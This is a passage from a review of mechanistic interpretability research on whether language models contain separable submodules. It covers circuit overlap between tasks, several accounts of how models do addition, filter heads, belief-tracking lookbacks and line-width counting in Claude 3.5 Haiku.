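The number of groups doesn't support the count of ten either, because the researchers choose how many groups the method returns. Qwen2.5-3B has about 400,000 MLP neurons, so ten groups of similar size would contain about 40,000 each. None of the groups could run alone, since they contain no attention heads. They resemble the subject modules that Roland and colleagues deliberately trained, in that both hold bodies of knowledge.

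### Circuits that share components

Testing whether a component serves only one function requires intervening on the network. Some earlier attempts used weight masks. A training procedure learns which of a network's weights it can set to zero while preserving performance on one task, and the remaining weights form a subnetwork for that task. In 2021, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber used these masks to locate modules and found that common kinds of network failed to reuse submodules.

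Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) point out in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* that setting weights to zero can damage a network for reasons unrelated to the task, because trained weights are rarely zero and the change can put the network in an abnormal state. Patching individual activations with values from another prompt largely avoids this problem, which is one reason later researchers compared circuits instead.

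In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) reproduced the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Medium, then studied a task in which the model reads a list of coloured objects and gives the colour of one of them. About 78 per cent of the attention heads in the circuits were common to both tasks, and interventions suggested that the model followed largely the same process in each. Both tasks require the model to choose one item from several in the prompt and repeat it.

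Shared heads can count for or against modularity, depending on what they do. In a well-designed program, many functions can call the same sorting routine. If the shared heads pick out an item in the same way whether it is a name or a colour, they are like that routine, and Luczkow could count them as one submodule that serves two tasks. The natural boundary would then be around the shared heads, and researchers who searched for a circuit one task at a time would draw it in the wrong place.

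An attention head that the model uses for both names and colours may do the same job each time, as part of a shared subroutine, or it may do unrelated jobs. In the second case, it belongs to two entangled mechanisms, and neither has a clear boundary. The two tasks could share 78 per cent of their heads in either case. To tell the cases apart, a researcher could edit the shared heads so that the model chooses the wrong name in a predictable way, then check whether it also chooses the wrong colour in that way. The interventions by Merullo and colleagues favour a shared subroutine, at least for these two closely related tasks.

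Models don't always reuse a circuit unchanged on new prompts. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Nainani and colleagues, who varied the wording of the indirect-object prompts and found that the model reused the circuit but with additional input connections. The 2026 paper advises against assuming that a circuit will or won't be reused in a new setting.

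Some shared parts may hold information for other parts to use, like a program's working memory, instead of carrying out a procedure, like a sorting function. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues claimed that language models have a distinct workspace of representations that the model can put into words. Such a workspace would be a kind of functional division, but it would divide representations by whether the model can report them, whereas Luczkow asks for parts that each perform a task.

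### Grammar, reasoning and arithmetic

Neuroscientists have argued that people use one network of brain regions for language and others for reasoning and arithmetic. Hanna and colleagues tested whether language models have a similar division. They compared formal skills, which concern the form of language, with functional skills, which involve using language to reason or recall facts. The formal tasks included subject-verb agreement and forming the plural of an invented word. The functional tasks included identifying indirect objects and naming capital cities.

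They studied five models from different families, with 2 to 8 billion parameters. For each task, they found the smallest circuit that recovered at least 85 per cent of the model's performance, then compared circuits in two ways. The first was intersection over union (IoU), the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number in either. If the circuits have $a$ and $b$ connections and share $s$ of them, then

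$$\text{IoU} = \frac{s}{a + b - s}$$

If one circuit has 100 connections, another has 300, and they share 60, the IoU is 60/340, or about 0.18. The second comparison was cross-task faithfulness, which measures how much of the model's performance on one task is recovered by running another task's circuit.

The median intersection over union (IoU) between tasks was 0.11, which is low but well above the roughly 0.01 expected for two random circuits that each contained 2 per cent of a model's connections. Formal tasks overlapped with one another only slightly more (0.15) than with functional tasks (0.11), so they did not share a single circuit for grammar. The highest overlap, 0.43, was between naming a country's capital and naming the country from its capital. Identifying indirect objects, reporting the colours of objects and tracking which object is in which box had an average IoU of 0.27.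 This is consistent with the finding by Merullo and colleagues, because two tasks can use many of the same heads but connect them differently.

Low overlap makes Luczkow's count of ten easier to reach, because circuits for ten unrelated tasks would probably be mostly distinct, at least in their connections. But Hanna and colleagues also found that every circuit included every MLP layer, and this shared "backbone" made up half or more of each circuit. The circuits can't be separated while they all depend on the same layers. Part of the overlap may come from treating each MLP layer as one unit, since two tasks could use different neurons in the same layer. When they compared circuits at the level of individual output dimensions, overlap was low between all tasks.

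Cross-task faithfulness gave somewhat better evidence of a division. The median was 0.11 between different formal tasks and 0.14 between different functional tasks, but only 0.01 to 0.05 between a formal and a functional task. When the team clustered the tasks by which circuits could perform them, the formal tasks formed their own group. But a circuit that recovers 11 per cent of the performance on another formal task can hardly do that task. The results fit a collection of fairly specialised circuits, with slight similarities within each type, better than two separate modules.

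In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) applied the same methods with tighter controls to three Qwen3 models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. To separate the effect of the task from that of the input, they gave the models the same sums in digits and in words, and also asked them to write an expression out in words without calculating it. The table shows cross-task faithfulness in Qwen3-8B for circuits that keep the top 2.5 per cent of connections. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and scores can exceed 1.

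| Circuit found on | Sums in digits | Sums in words | Writing out an expression | Subject-verb agreement | Choosing "he" or "she" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums in digits | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.40 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| Sums in words | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | −0.01 | 0.03 |
| Writing out an expression | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 1.13 | 0.48 |
| Choosing "he" or "she" | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 1.01 |

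The two arithmetic circuits are nearly interchangeable, which is good evidence that Qwen3-8B uses much of the same machinery for sums in either notation. Neither circuit works for grammar, and Kisako and colleagues conclude that arithmetic and language rely on largely separate circuits.

The separation is weaker when the grammar circuits are tested on arithmetic. The two circuits recover about a quarter of the model's performance, or around 40 per cent of what the arithmetic circuit recovers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the arithmetic circuits also recover 25 to 30 per cent of the performance on subject-verb agreement. In Qwen3-8B, the circuit for writing out an expression, a task that involves no calculation, does four fifths as well on sums in digits as the circuit found on those sums. Kisako and colleagues suggest that fixed-size circuits include connections that a simple task doesn't need. When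 they used the smallest circuits that reached 85 per cent faithfulness, this transfer fell and the separation between arithmetic and language was clearer.

Another experiment tested whether models share a mechanism for working out structure. In one task, the model had to identify which part of an expression such as "6 + 2 * 5" to calculate first. In the other, it had to identify the head word of the lowest constituent in short sentences such as "many students study". In Qwen3-8B, the circuit for expressions scored 0.57 on its own task but 0.14 on sentences, and the circuit for sentences scored 0.69 on its own task but 0.18 on expressions. The circuit for expressions was also not clearly part of the arithmetic circuit, so the models may not work out the order of operations as a separate step when they calculate.

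Kisako and colleagues used one method to find circuits, wrote all their prompts in English, and scored mainly the first token of each answer. They warn that circuits with little overlap are not necessarily independent, because a few shared connections may be very important to several tasks. A stricter test would remove everything that only the arithmetic circuit uses and check whether the model can no longer do arithmetic but still handles grammar.

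## Arithmetic as a candidate submodule

Addition is the first of Luczkow's three examples, and interpretability researchers have studied it more than any other calculation in large language models. Most of these researchers use short sums in which each number fits in one token. Llama 3 8B, for example, has a token for every whole number up to 999, so given the prompt "347+231=" it has to produce "578" in a single pass, with no written working.

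Researchers broadly agree that a few attention heads copy the two numbers to the last token, where MLP layers in the second half of the model compute the answer. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, used activation patching to find such a circuit in Llama 3 8B. Its faithfulness averaged 0.96 across addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. They could reliably read the answer from the last token's activations only from about layer 16 of 32 onward. Researchers disagree about what the MLP neurons do with the numbers to produce the answer.

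### Many simple rules

Nikankin and colleagues think that the neurons apply a large collection of simple rules. Each important neuron becomes active when the numbers fit some pattern, such as an even first number or a result between 150 and 180. Many of these neurons directly raise the scores of answers that fit the pattern, while others pass information to later layers. Let $a_n$ be the activation of neuron $n$, $v_n$ the vector it writes, and $u_r$ the direction that scores the answer $r$. Ignoring effects that pass through later layers, the neurons together add

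$$\sum_n a_n\,(v_n \cdot u_r)$$

to the score of $r$. No single neuron has to know the answer. Take 226 − 68, and suppose that one neuron favours results from 150 to 180, another favours even results, and another favours results that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. Only 158, 168 and 178 get a push from all of them, and one more neuron that favours results below 165 would put 158 ahead.

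Only a small share of the neurons matter. Nikankin and colleagues kept 200 in each middle and late layer, about 1.5 per cent, and the circuit still worked well. They then inspected the neurons and defined a list of patterns, and an automatic check matched 91 per cent of the important neurons to at least one pattern. A neuron matched a pattern if the sums that activated it most overlapped by more than 60 per cent with those the pattern predicted.

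To test whether the model uses these rules, the researchers removed all the neurons of one type. Accuracy on sums that fitted the pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent, and fell less on other sums. They also chose neurons separately for each sum, using only its numbers and correct answer to decide which rules should apply. Removing 25 such neurons per layer brought Pythia-6.9B's accuracy close to zero, which is good evidence that the model relies mostly on these rules.

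The account explains mistakes less well. Nikankin and colleagues expected fewer matching neurons for the sums that Llama got wrong, but found slightly more. The neurons' combined push towards the right answer was only a little weaker on those sums.

### Adding by rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, give a more orderly account. They propose that a model stores a number $a$ as a point on a helix:

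$$h_a = C\,B(a)^\top$$

$$B(a) = \Big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k}\Big]$$

Here $h_a$ is the residual stream at the number's token, and $C$ is a matrix fitted to the model. Each cosine and sine pair works like a clock dial with $T$ hours. On the dial with $T = 10$, the numbers 7, 17 and 27 share the same position, so the position gives the last digit. The plain $a$ at the start adds a straight line, which stretches the circles into a helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark used four dials, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100.

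To add $b$, the model turns each dial forward by $b$ hours. For 47 + 38, the ten-hour dial wraps around from 7 to 5, and the hundred-hour dial goes from 47 to 85. The hundred-hour dial alone would give the answer if the model could read it perfectly, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on it. They are 36 degrees apart on the ten-hour dial and opposite each other on the two-hour dial, so these smaller dials help separate 85 from 84 and 86.

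Kantamneni and Tegmark did their most detailed work on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. They replaced the activation at a number's token with the nearest point on the fitted helix, which takes only nine values to specify. This restored the right answer's score by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation. The figure was 6.13 for nine dimensions chosen by principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, and 3.09 for a polynomial. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no such effect, so the formula isn't so flexible that it would fit any data.

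They then found that attention heads in GPT-J, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the helices for $a$ and $b$ to the last token. MLP layers 14 to 18 build the helix for $a + b$, and later MLP layers convert it into an answer. GPT-J could complete 80 per cent of the sums when about 1 per cent of its neurons were kept and the rest were set to their average values.

The rotation itself is missing from this evidence. Turning a dial requires something like the identity

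$$\cos\tfrac{2\pi(a+b)}{T} = \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\cos\tfrac{2\pi b}{T} - \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\sin\tfrac{2\pi b}{T}$$

and Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate this calculation in the model. They know what goes into layers 14 to 18 and what comes out, but not how one becomes the other. Small networks trained on modular addition sometimes use circles in a different way, so finding circles doesn't establish which procedure a model follows. The helix for the sum also had less influence on the answer in Llama 3.1 8B than in GPT-J, and Kantamneni and Tegmark allow that rotation could be one of several methods that a model combines.

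### A rough size and a last digit

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to study addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku and found two parallel paths. One estimates the sum, and the other computes its last digit. The last-digit path resembles a lookup table. One of its features is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it promotes answers that end in 5.

Neither path is enough alone. For 36 + 59, a last digit of 5 leaves possibilities such as 85, 95 and 105, and 95 is the closest to a rough estimate in the low nineties. A person adding in columns would carry a 1 from the units to the tens. If the estimate is accurate to within about five, the model doesn't need a separate carrying step, because the estimate already includes that extra ten.

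### A group of neurons for each digit

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, argue that models have separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds. This account is the closest to a set of distinct parts. To find the groups, they gave each neuron a Fisher score for each digit position. In 347 + 231, the pair of units digits is 7 and 1. Let $n_c$ be the number of sums with digit pair $c$, let $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c^2$ be the mean and variance of the neuron's activation on those sums, and let $\mu$ be its overall mean. The score is

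$$F = \frac{\sum_c n_c\,(\mu_c - \mu)^2}{\sum_c n_c\,\sigma_c^2}$$

A neuron scores high if its activation depends mainly on that pair of digits. Neurons that score above a chosen threshold form the group for that position.

Baeumel and colleagues tested the groups with interchange interventions. For example, a researcher records the units group's activations on 261 + 512 = 773 and inserts them while the model computes 347 + 231 = 578. If the group controls only the units digit, the model's answer should change from 578 to 573, with the 3 coming from 773. The table shows how often the answer changed to exactly the predicted number, over 200 pairs of problems for each operation.

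| Model | Operation | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Addition | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | Subtraction | 49% | 19.5% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | Addition | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | Subtraction | 20.5% | 7.5% | 10.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Addition | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Subtraction | 64% | 53% | 54.5% |

Hardly any of these changes could be luck, because the predicted answer is a specific three-digit number that is wrong for both sums. In Llama 3 8B, for example, swapping the hundreds group raised the average probability of the predicted answer from 0.23 per cent to 45.79 per cent.

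But the groups are not cleanly separable parts of the calculation. When Baeumel and colleagues swapped the units group in the 8B model, the original answer lost 79 points of probability, but the answer the swap should have produced gained only 31. Another 11 points went to answers in which the tens digit had changed too, and about 30 went to numbers that no mixture of the two sums' digits would produce. These are the best results from seven thresholds. In the 70B model, the original answer lost only 29 to 41 points on addition, so much of that model's calculation probably happens outside the groups.

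The groups are also very large, with an average of 60.3 per cent of the MLP neurons in the relevant layers of Llama 3 8B, or about 8,600 per layer. Nikankin and colleagues needed 200 per layer. The difference comes mostly from what each team measured. A Fisher score shows that a neuron's activity varies with a pair of digits, which can be true even if the model can compute the sum without that neuron. Baeumel and colleagues report that the three groups share less than 2 per cent of their neurons at thresholds of 0.7 and above, but the thresholds that worked best for the units and tens were lower.

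Carrying is a more basic problem. Baeumel and colleagues identified the groups using only sums without carries, to keep the digits independent. Then, while the model was computing 347 + 231, they replaced the units group's activations with those from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 makes 12. If the units group passed on the carry, the answer would be 582, but the probability of 572 rose far more. The same happened between the tens and the hundreds, so the model presumably handles carries elsewhere. The tens neurons may read the units digits directly from the residual stream, where the swap leaves the original numbers unchanged. In any case, building a working adder from the three groups would also require finding the mechanism that does the carrying.

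How a model splits numbers into tokens affects what it has to compute. Gemma 2 9B reads and writes one digit at a time, so right after "347+231=" it only has to produce the 5 of 578. Baeumel and colleagues found a large hundreds group in this model, a tens group that shrank after a few layers, and no units group. A description of how Llama adds may therefore not apply to a model with a different tokenizer.

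### One mechanism described at several levels

Despite their different names, all four accounts divide the problem into finding the answer's last digit and finding its approximate size.

| Account | Last digit | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rules | Neurons for even results, or for remainders after division by 5 | Neurons for ranges, such as 150 to 180 |
| Rotation | Dials with periods of 2, 5 and 10 | The hundred-hour dial and the straight line |
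| Haiku's two paths | Lookup features for pairs of last digits | Features for rough size |
| Digit groups | The units group | The tens and hundreds groups |

Baeumel and colleagues examined the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each digit position in each layer and found many of the patterns that Nikankin and colleagues had described. The patterns usually fit the digit position. For example, a neuron that responds to even results was in the units group, and one that responds to results from 900 to 999 was in the hundreds group. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the simple rules may be fragments of a digit-by-digit procedure, although their check was small and done by eye.

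The rule and dial accounts are also compatible. *Arithmetic in the Wild* identifies 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, about 0.2 per cent of that layer's MLP neurons, and divides them into clusters that each compute the sum for a dial of one period. Each neuron's activity repeats with a certain period as the sum rises, and the neuron writes to the dial with the same period. Such a neuron looks like a rule about remainders when examined alone, but it could be part of a cluster that turns a dial.

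So the accounts mostly describe one mechanism at different levels of detail, but they differ on whether it counts as an algorithm. Turning a dial gives the right answer for any two numbers, whereas memorised rules work only where training has supplied enough of them. The evidence on longer numbers favours the rules. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) tested whether remainders of the numbers and their sum were present in a model's activations. Training improved this representation, but accuracy still collapsed on numbers with more digits. The paper cautions that a model could fail on longer numbers either because it doesn't represent them correctly or because it doesn't apply the procedure correctly.

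The dispute matters less for the 2028 question, which requires only that the task be understandable. But a collection of rules is harder to separate from the rest of the model, because each neuron contributes only a little and there is no natural cutoff for which neurons to include.

### Months, citations, code and pictures

An adder that the model uses only after an equals sign would be a rather narrow submodule. *Arithmetic in the Wild* has the best evidence of wider use. When Llama 3.1 8B is asked "What month is six months after August?", it appears to add 6 and 8 to get 14, then convert 14 to February. It does this even though it represents the months on a circle and could instead move six steps around that circle.

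Several experiments support this. When the researchers swapped either the starting month or the number of months to add just before the MLP in layer 18, the answer changed as predicted more than 95 per cent of the time. When they swapped the starting month just after the MLP, the success rate was about 80 percentage points lower, so the MLP had apparently begun to combine the two inputs. They found the same pattern for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

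They also moved results between tasks. Inserting the result of "6+8=" into a question about months tended to produce "February". Inserting the result of "six months after August" into a sum tended to produce 14, although Llama sometimes answered 114. Counting those answers as matches, Llama gave the predicted number more than 60 per cent of the time, and it never answered with a month. The transfer also worked for some months questions that Llama had answered incorrectly, such as "twenty months after October". The inserted result was the correct sum in 63 per cent of these trials. In those cases Llama had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month (for example, 30 into June).

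Haiku reuses its lookup features outside plain addition problems. Lindsey and colleagues found the feature for 6 + 9 active in an academic citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, and the model was adding 36 to 1959 to predict the citation's year, 1995. When they replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as expected, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. In a line of code that multiplied (4 + 5) by 3, the features for 4 + 5 promoted the answer 9 but also fed later features that used the 9 to reach 27. The same lookup can therefore supply a final answer or an intermediate step. The graphs did not show how the model recognises that a citation calls for addition.

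The evidence on word problems is weaker. Kisako and colleagues tested school word problems alongside their arithmetic and grammar tasks, and found that the circuit for word problems fell between the circuits for calculating and for rewriting expressions. But the models had to answer immediately, and Qwen3-8B got only 37 per cent right and Llama-3.1-8B 11 per cent, so these circuits may reveal little about how a model solves word problems when it succeeds.

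In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model represents a result in the same way regardless of how it reaches it. They gave Gemma 4 12B addition and subtraction problems with numbers below 100, both as text and as pictures of text. For each of the four combinations of operation and format, they learned a 22-dimensional subspace in which swapping activations changed the answer, then tested that subspace on the other combinations. When the format was the same but the operation differed, a subspace learned for one task had 77 per cent of the effect of the subspace learned for the task being tested. When the operation was the same but the format differed, it had only 53 per cent, but a rotation and a change of scale raised this to 91 per cent.

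The model thus seems to arrange results in the same pattern in each case, though along different directions for text and pictures. It may still calculate them with different parts. Juan and colleagues intervened at layer 43 of 48, probably after the model had done most of the calculation. Baeumel and colleagues found little overlap between the neurons for addition and subtraction in Llama 3 8B. Of the 100 highest-scoring neurons per layer, the two operations shared 19 per cent for the units digit, 9 per cent for the tens and 20 per cent for the hundreds.

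Gemma 4 also raises doubts about how widely the dials apply. The 11 directions in the subspace that best matched dials recovered only 23 per cent of the effect of a full swap, compared with 84 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B. Gemma 4 writes its answers digit by digit, but it holds information about more than the digit it is about to write. When Juan and colleagues took pairs of results that began with the same digit and swapped only the directions that don't affect the current digit, the next digit changed to the predicted one 78 per cent of the time.

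### Addition against the five conditions

Addition comes close to meeting the isolation condition, but nobody in these studies ran an adder outside its model. The closest is the reduced circuit of Nikankin and colleagues, which keeps 200 neurons in each of 16 layers, a few attention heads and the early layers that prepare the numbers, and fixes everything else at its average over arithmetic prompts. A stricter test would supply the neurons that combine the numbers directly with the representations of $a$ and $b$, and check whether they produce the representation of $a + b$ for every pair. The 28 neurons in *Arithmetic in the Wild* look like the best candidates because there are few of them and they lie in a single layer. They would still need other layers to translate numbers into dials and back, just as a function in a program needs inputs in the right format.

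The second condition is the easiest to meet, because people already understand addition. An accurate description of the submodule would have to include its limits, as in "adds two whole numbers when the result is below 1,000".

The evidence for addition is strongest on proof of use. Researchers have changed one digit of an answer, turned a sum into a predicted month, and shifted the year in a citation by altering one pair of last digits. But these interventions all replace an intermediate or final result, whereas Luczkow's quicksort test changes the procedure. The equivalent for addition would be to edit the part so that it always adds one too many, or subtracts, and check whether the model makes that mistake in sums, months and code. *Arithmetic in the Wild* describes something close to this, setting the dials to a chosen total, but the researchers had to use ten times the normal strength.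 They take this as a sign that the dials alone may not fully control the answer.

The newer models are capable enough, but GPT-J is probably less capable than OPT-66B. This matters because the layer-by-layer account of rotation comes mainly from GPT-J.

Arithmetic helps least with reaching the count of ten. A generous count could list each digit group for each operation, but months, weekdays, hours and plain sums all seem to use one adder in Llama 3.1 8B, which a stricter count would include only once. Dividing arithmetic by operation is more natural, but the operations are only partly separate. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 45 per cent of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it. Even if all four operations counted, the other six submodules would have to come from outside basic arithmetic.

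## Filtering, lookup and counting in large models

Outside arithmetic, the best candidate submodules so far pick items out of a list, retrieve something mentioned earlier in a prompt, or count characters.

### Filter heads

Many programming languages have a "filter" function, which takes a list and a test and returns the items that pass. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) describes a close counterpart in Llama-3.3-70B. If a prompt lists a bus, a peach, a scooter, a phone and a pen and then asks for the fruit, certain attention heads in the middle layers attend from the last token to "peach".

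The team proposed that the query in these heads holds the test ("is this a fruit?") and that each key holds the meaning of an item. They checked this by patching only the query:

1. Ask for the fruit among cherry, knife, pen and ambulance, and record the head's query at the last token.
2. Ask for the vehicle among binder, peach, watch, scooter and phone. The head attends to "scooter".
3. Repeat the second run with the query from the first. If the query holds the test, the head should attend to "peach".

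The head's attention moved as predicted. But swapping the query in one head often failed to change the model's answer, because other filter heads and backup mechanisms counteracted the swap. The team therefore searched for a set of heads to swap together. They gave each head $h$ a mask $m_h$ of 1 or 0 and replaced its query with

$$m_h\, q_h^{source} + (1 - m_h)\, q_h^{dest}$$

The search looked for the masks that minimise

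$$-\,\text{logit}(t) + \frac{1}{|C|-1} \sum_{c \neq t} \text{logit}(c) + \lambda \sum_h m_h$$

where $C$ is the second list, $t$ is the item on it that passes the first prompt's test (the peach), and a logit is the model's raw score for an answer. The last term charges for each extra head. With the best value of $\lambda$, the search kept 79 heads, less than 2 per cent of the total.

The causality score is the share of prompt pairs in which the swap makes the model rank $t$ above every other item on the second list. Neither original prompt has $t$ as its right answer, so the model cannot succeed by copying either answer. The table shows the scores for heads that the team found using only questions about types of object.

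| What the question tests | Llama-3.3-70B | Gemma-2-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Type of object | 0.863 | 0.824 |
| A person's profession | 0.836 | 0.770 |
| The country a landmark is in | 0.576 | 0.410 |
| A person's nationality | 0.504 | 0.305 |
| Whether a word rhymes with another | 0.041 | 0.018 |

The same heads work almost as well for professions as for objects. They do less well on nationalities and landmarks, apparently because the model has not always retrieved the relevant fact before the heads run. Starting the prompt with an instruction to recall the people's nationalities raised Llama's score from 0.504 to 0.625, and a similar instruction raised the landmark score to 0.670. The heads fail on rhymes, which suggests that they filter by meaning and that the model handles sound in some other way.

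Sen Sharma and colleagues also tested a simpler explanation, that the query holds the answer to the first prompt, which could work because "cherry" resembles "peach" more than it resembles "scooter". They took queries from prompts whose lists contained no right answer, and causality was still 0.80. When they added the query for fruit to the query for vehicles, the model chose a fruit or a vehicle 65 per cent of the time. To test the keys, they transferred a query and also swapped the keys of the matching item and an unrelated one. The model chose the unrelated item in 78 per cent of cases.

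The test also works across languages. In Gemma-2-27B, the team moved queries between prompts in English, Spanish, French, Hindi and Thai, and causality stayed between 0.76 and 0.85 for every pair of languages. Changing the list from a single line to bullet points made little difference.

### Which tasks depend on them

To test whether the model needs these heads, the team blocked them from moving any information from the list to the last token. The team searched for heads separately on each of six tasks and used only prompts that Llama had answered correctly.

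| Task | Heads removed | Accuracy afterwards | After removing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the matching item | 79 | 22.5% | 99.6% |
| Give the letter of the matching item | 45 | 0.4% | 100% |
| Name the first match | 81 | 13.1% | 97.3% |
| Name the last match | 145 | 9.2% | 99.4% |
| Count the matches | 64 | 89.8% | 99.2% |
| Say whether there is a match | 21 | 98.6% | 99.2% |

The model relies heavily on filter heads to select an item, and the four selection tasks share many of the same heads. It evidently has another way to check whether a match exists. Heads found on the counting task partly work for selection, but heads found on selection tasks fail at counting, so counting probably uses some filter heads along with other components that nobody has identified.

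The test transfers between tasks less well than the heads do. A query taken from a prompt that asks for the first or last fruit works poorly in the other tasks, perhaps because it combines the test for whether an item is a fruit with information about which fruit to choose.

### When the question comes before the list

All these results are for prompts that give the list before the question. If the question comes first, swapping queries between prompts has almost no effect (a causality of 0.055 in Gemma-2-27B), although the model answers just as accurately. With this order, the model can check each item as it reads it, and Sen Sharma and colleagues proposed that it stores a flag at each item's token to mark whether the item matches.

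They tested this by replacing each item's activations with those from a neutral text that contained the same word but no question, which would erase any flag. Llama's accuracy fell to 46 per cent when the question came first, but only to 96 per cent when it came last. They then added the flag to an item that answered none of the questions involved. The model chose that item when the question came first, but the flag made little difference when the question came last.

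In programming, lazy evaluation puts off a calculation until the result is needed, while eager evaluation does it in advance. Llama does both, and the two methods overlap. Queries taken from prompts with the question first still had a causality of 0.398 when the team moved them into prompts with the question last. Extracting only the filter heads would therefore capture only part of how the model filters.

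### How close this comes to reversing a sort

The filter-head experiment has much the same form as Luczkow's test of reversing a sort. Researchers change one input to the mechanism, and the model gives a specific answer that is wrong for its prompt but right for the new criterion. The transferred query overrides even an explicit instruction in the prompt.

However, in programming terms, the swap calls the same filter function with a different argument, the test. To change the function itself, Sen Sharma and colleagues would have to edit the heads to select the items that fail whatever test they are given, then check that the model reversed its answers to all such questions. They report no such edit. The distinction may matter less than it seems, because programmers often reverse a sort by giving the sorting function a different comparison rule, which is also a change of argument.

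The heads also fall short on isolation, since the team always ran them inside the full model. The nearest they came to running one alone was to use a single head as a classifier. They recorded its query $q_k$ for each of 16 categories, took the activation $x$ for an object's name, and chose the category with the largest value of

$$q_k \cdot W_K x$$

where $W_K$ is the head's key matrix. This sorted 238 objects into categories well without any training. The comparison at the heart of filtering can therefore run on its own, but both of its inputs are activations that the rest of the model has to produce. Earlier layers must work out what a peach is and turn the question into a query.

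It is also unclear what the heads pass on. When the team transferred the heads' outputs instead of their queries, this raised the probability of both the right answer to the first prompt and the item in the second list at the position that answer held in the first. The heads may write both the item and its place in the list, or later filter heads may be repeating the test.

The team found similar heads in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, with causality scores of 0.826 and 0.856 on types of object. However, they transferred less well between tasks. All four models come from two families, and models from other families may filter differently.

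### Tracking what characters believe

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) describes a mechanism in Llama-3-70B, Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B that also relies on position in a list. The models were given short stories in which two characters each fill a container. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither can see what the other does. The model has to say what Carla believes the cup contains.

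The proposed algorithm resembles a program that uses pointers, which are values that record where to find other values:

1. The model gives each character, container and drink a label for its order of appearance. Carla is the second character, the cup is the second container and coffee is the second drink.
2. It copies the labels for Carla and the cup to the token "coffee", next to the label "second drink". The copied labels act as an address.
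3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, it copies their labels to the last token, where they act as a pointer. Attention matches the pointer to the address and retrieves "second drink".
4. "Second drink" then serves as another pointer, which retrieves the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call each retrieval a lookback. They tested the last step with an interchange intervention, replacing the activation at the final token with one from another story, in which the right answer was "tea" and the tea came first. In Llama-3-70B, which has 80 layers, a swap after layer 56 made the model answer "tea" in all 80 pairs of stories. A swap between layers 34 and 52 consistently made it answer "beer", the first drink in the original story. This predicted answer is wrong for both questions, so it would be hard to get by accident, and the model could not have been copying either correct answer.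 The swap must have transferred something like "first drink".

Similar swaps located the order labels at the character and container tokens in layers 20 to 34, and the addresses at the drink tokens in layers 33 to 38.

When a story says that one character can see the other, the model appears to use another lookback to give the observer the other character's knowledge. Swapping only the sentence about visibility worked in layers 10 to 23, and swapping only the question and answer worked after layer 31. In the layers between, only swapping both at once worked. A pointer and an address should behave this way, because changing only one leaves a mismatch. The team could not determine exactly what this lookback retrieves.

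The account is one of the most complete descriptions of an algorithm in a large model, but it does not describe a separable part. The swaps replaced the whole activation at a token, or a subspace of it, which showed where the model keeps each variable but did not identify a set of heads that someone could extract and run. The stories also followed a template, and the team analysed only those that the models had answered correctly, though they report that the mechanism carries over to a second set of stories. The model uses the same pattern to link a character to a drink, to fetch the drink's name and to handle visibility, which could count as one submodule used three times or three submodules of the same kind.

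### Counting characters in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Some documents have lines of a fixed maximum width, and a model trained on them learns to predict where each line will break. This task is harder than it looks because a language model receives tokens, not letters. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku does it, using prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters. In one example, each line holds up to 50 characters and the current line has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten characters with its space and full stop, so the model should start a new line.

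Haiku represents the number of characters so far as a position on a curve that twists through six dimensions of the residual stream, somewhat like the helix in the work on addition. Separate features represent the width of earlier lines. To compare the two, the model uses what the team calls boundary heads. If $c_i$ is the vector for a count of $i$ and $w_k$ the vector for a width of $k$, a boundary head's attention score

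$$(W_Q\, c_i) \cdot (W_K\, w_k)$$

is highest when $k$ is slightly larger than $i$, meaning that the line is nearly full. This works for any width. A single boundary head gives an ambiguous reading (one of them responds similarly to 5 and 17 remaining characters), so the model combines about three heads, each most sensitive at a different distance from the edge.

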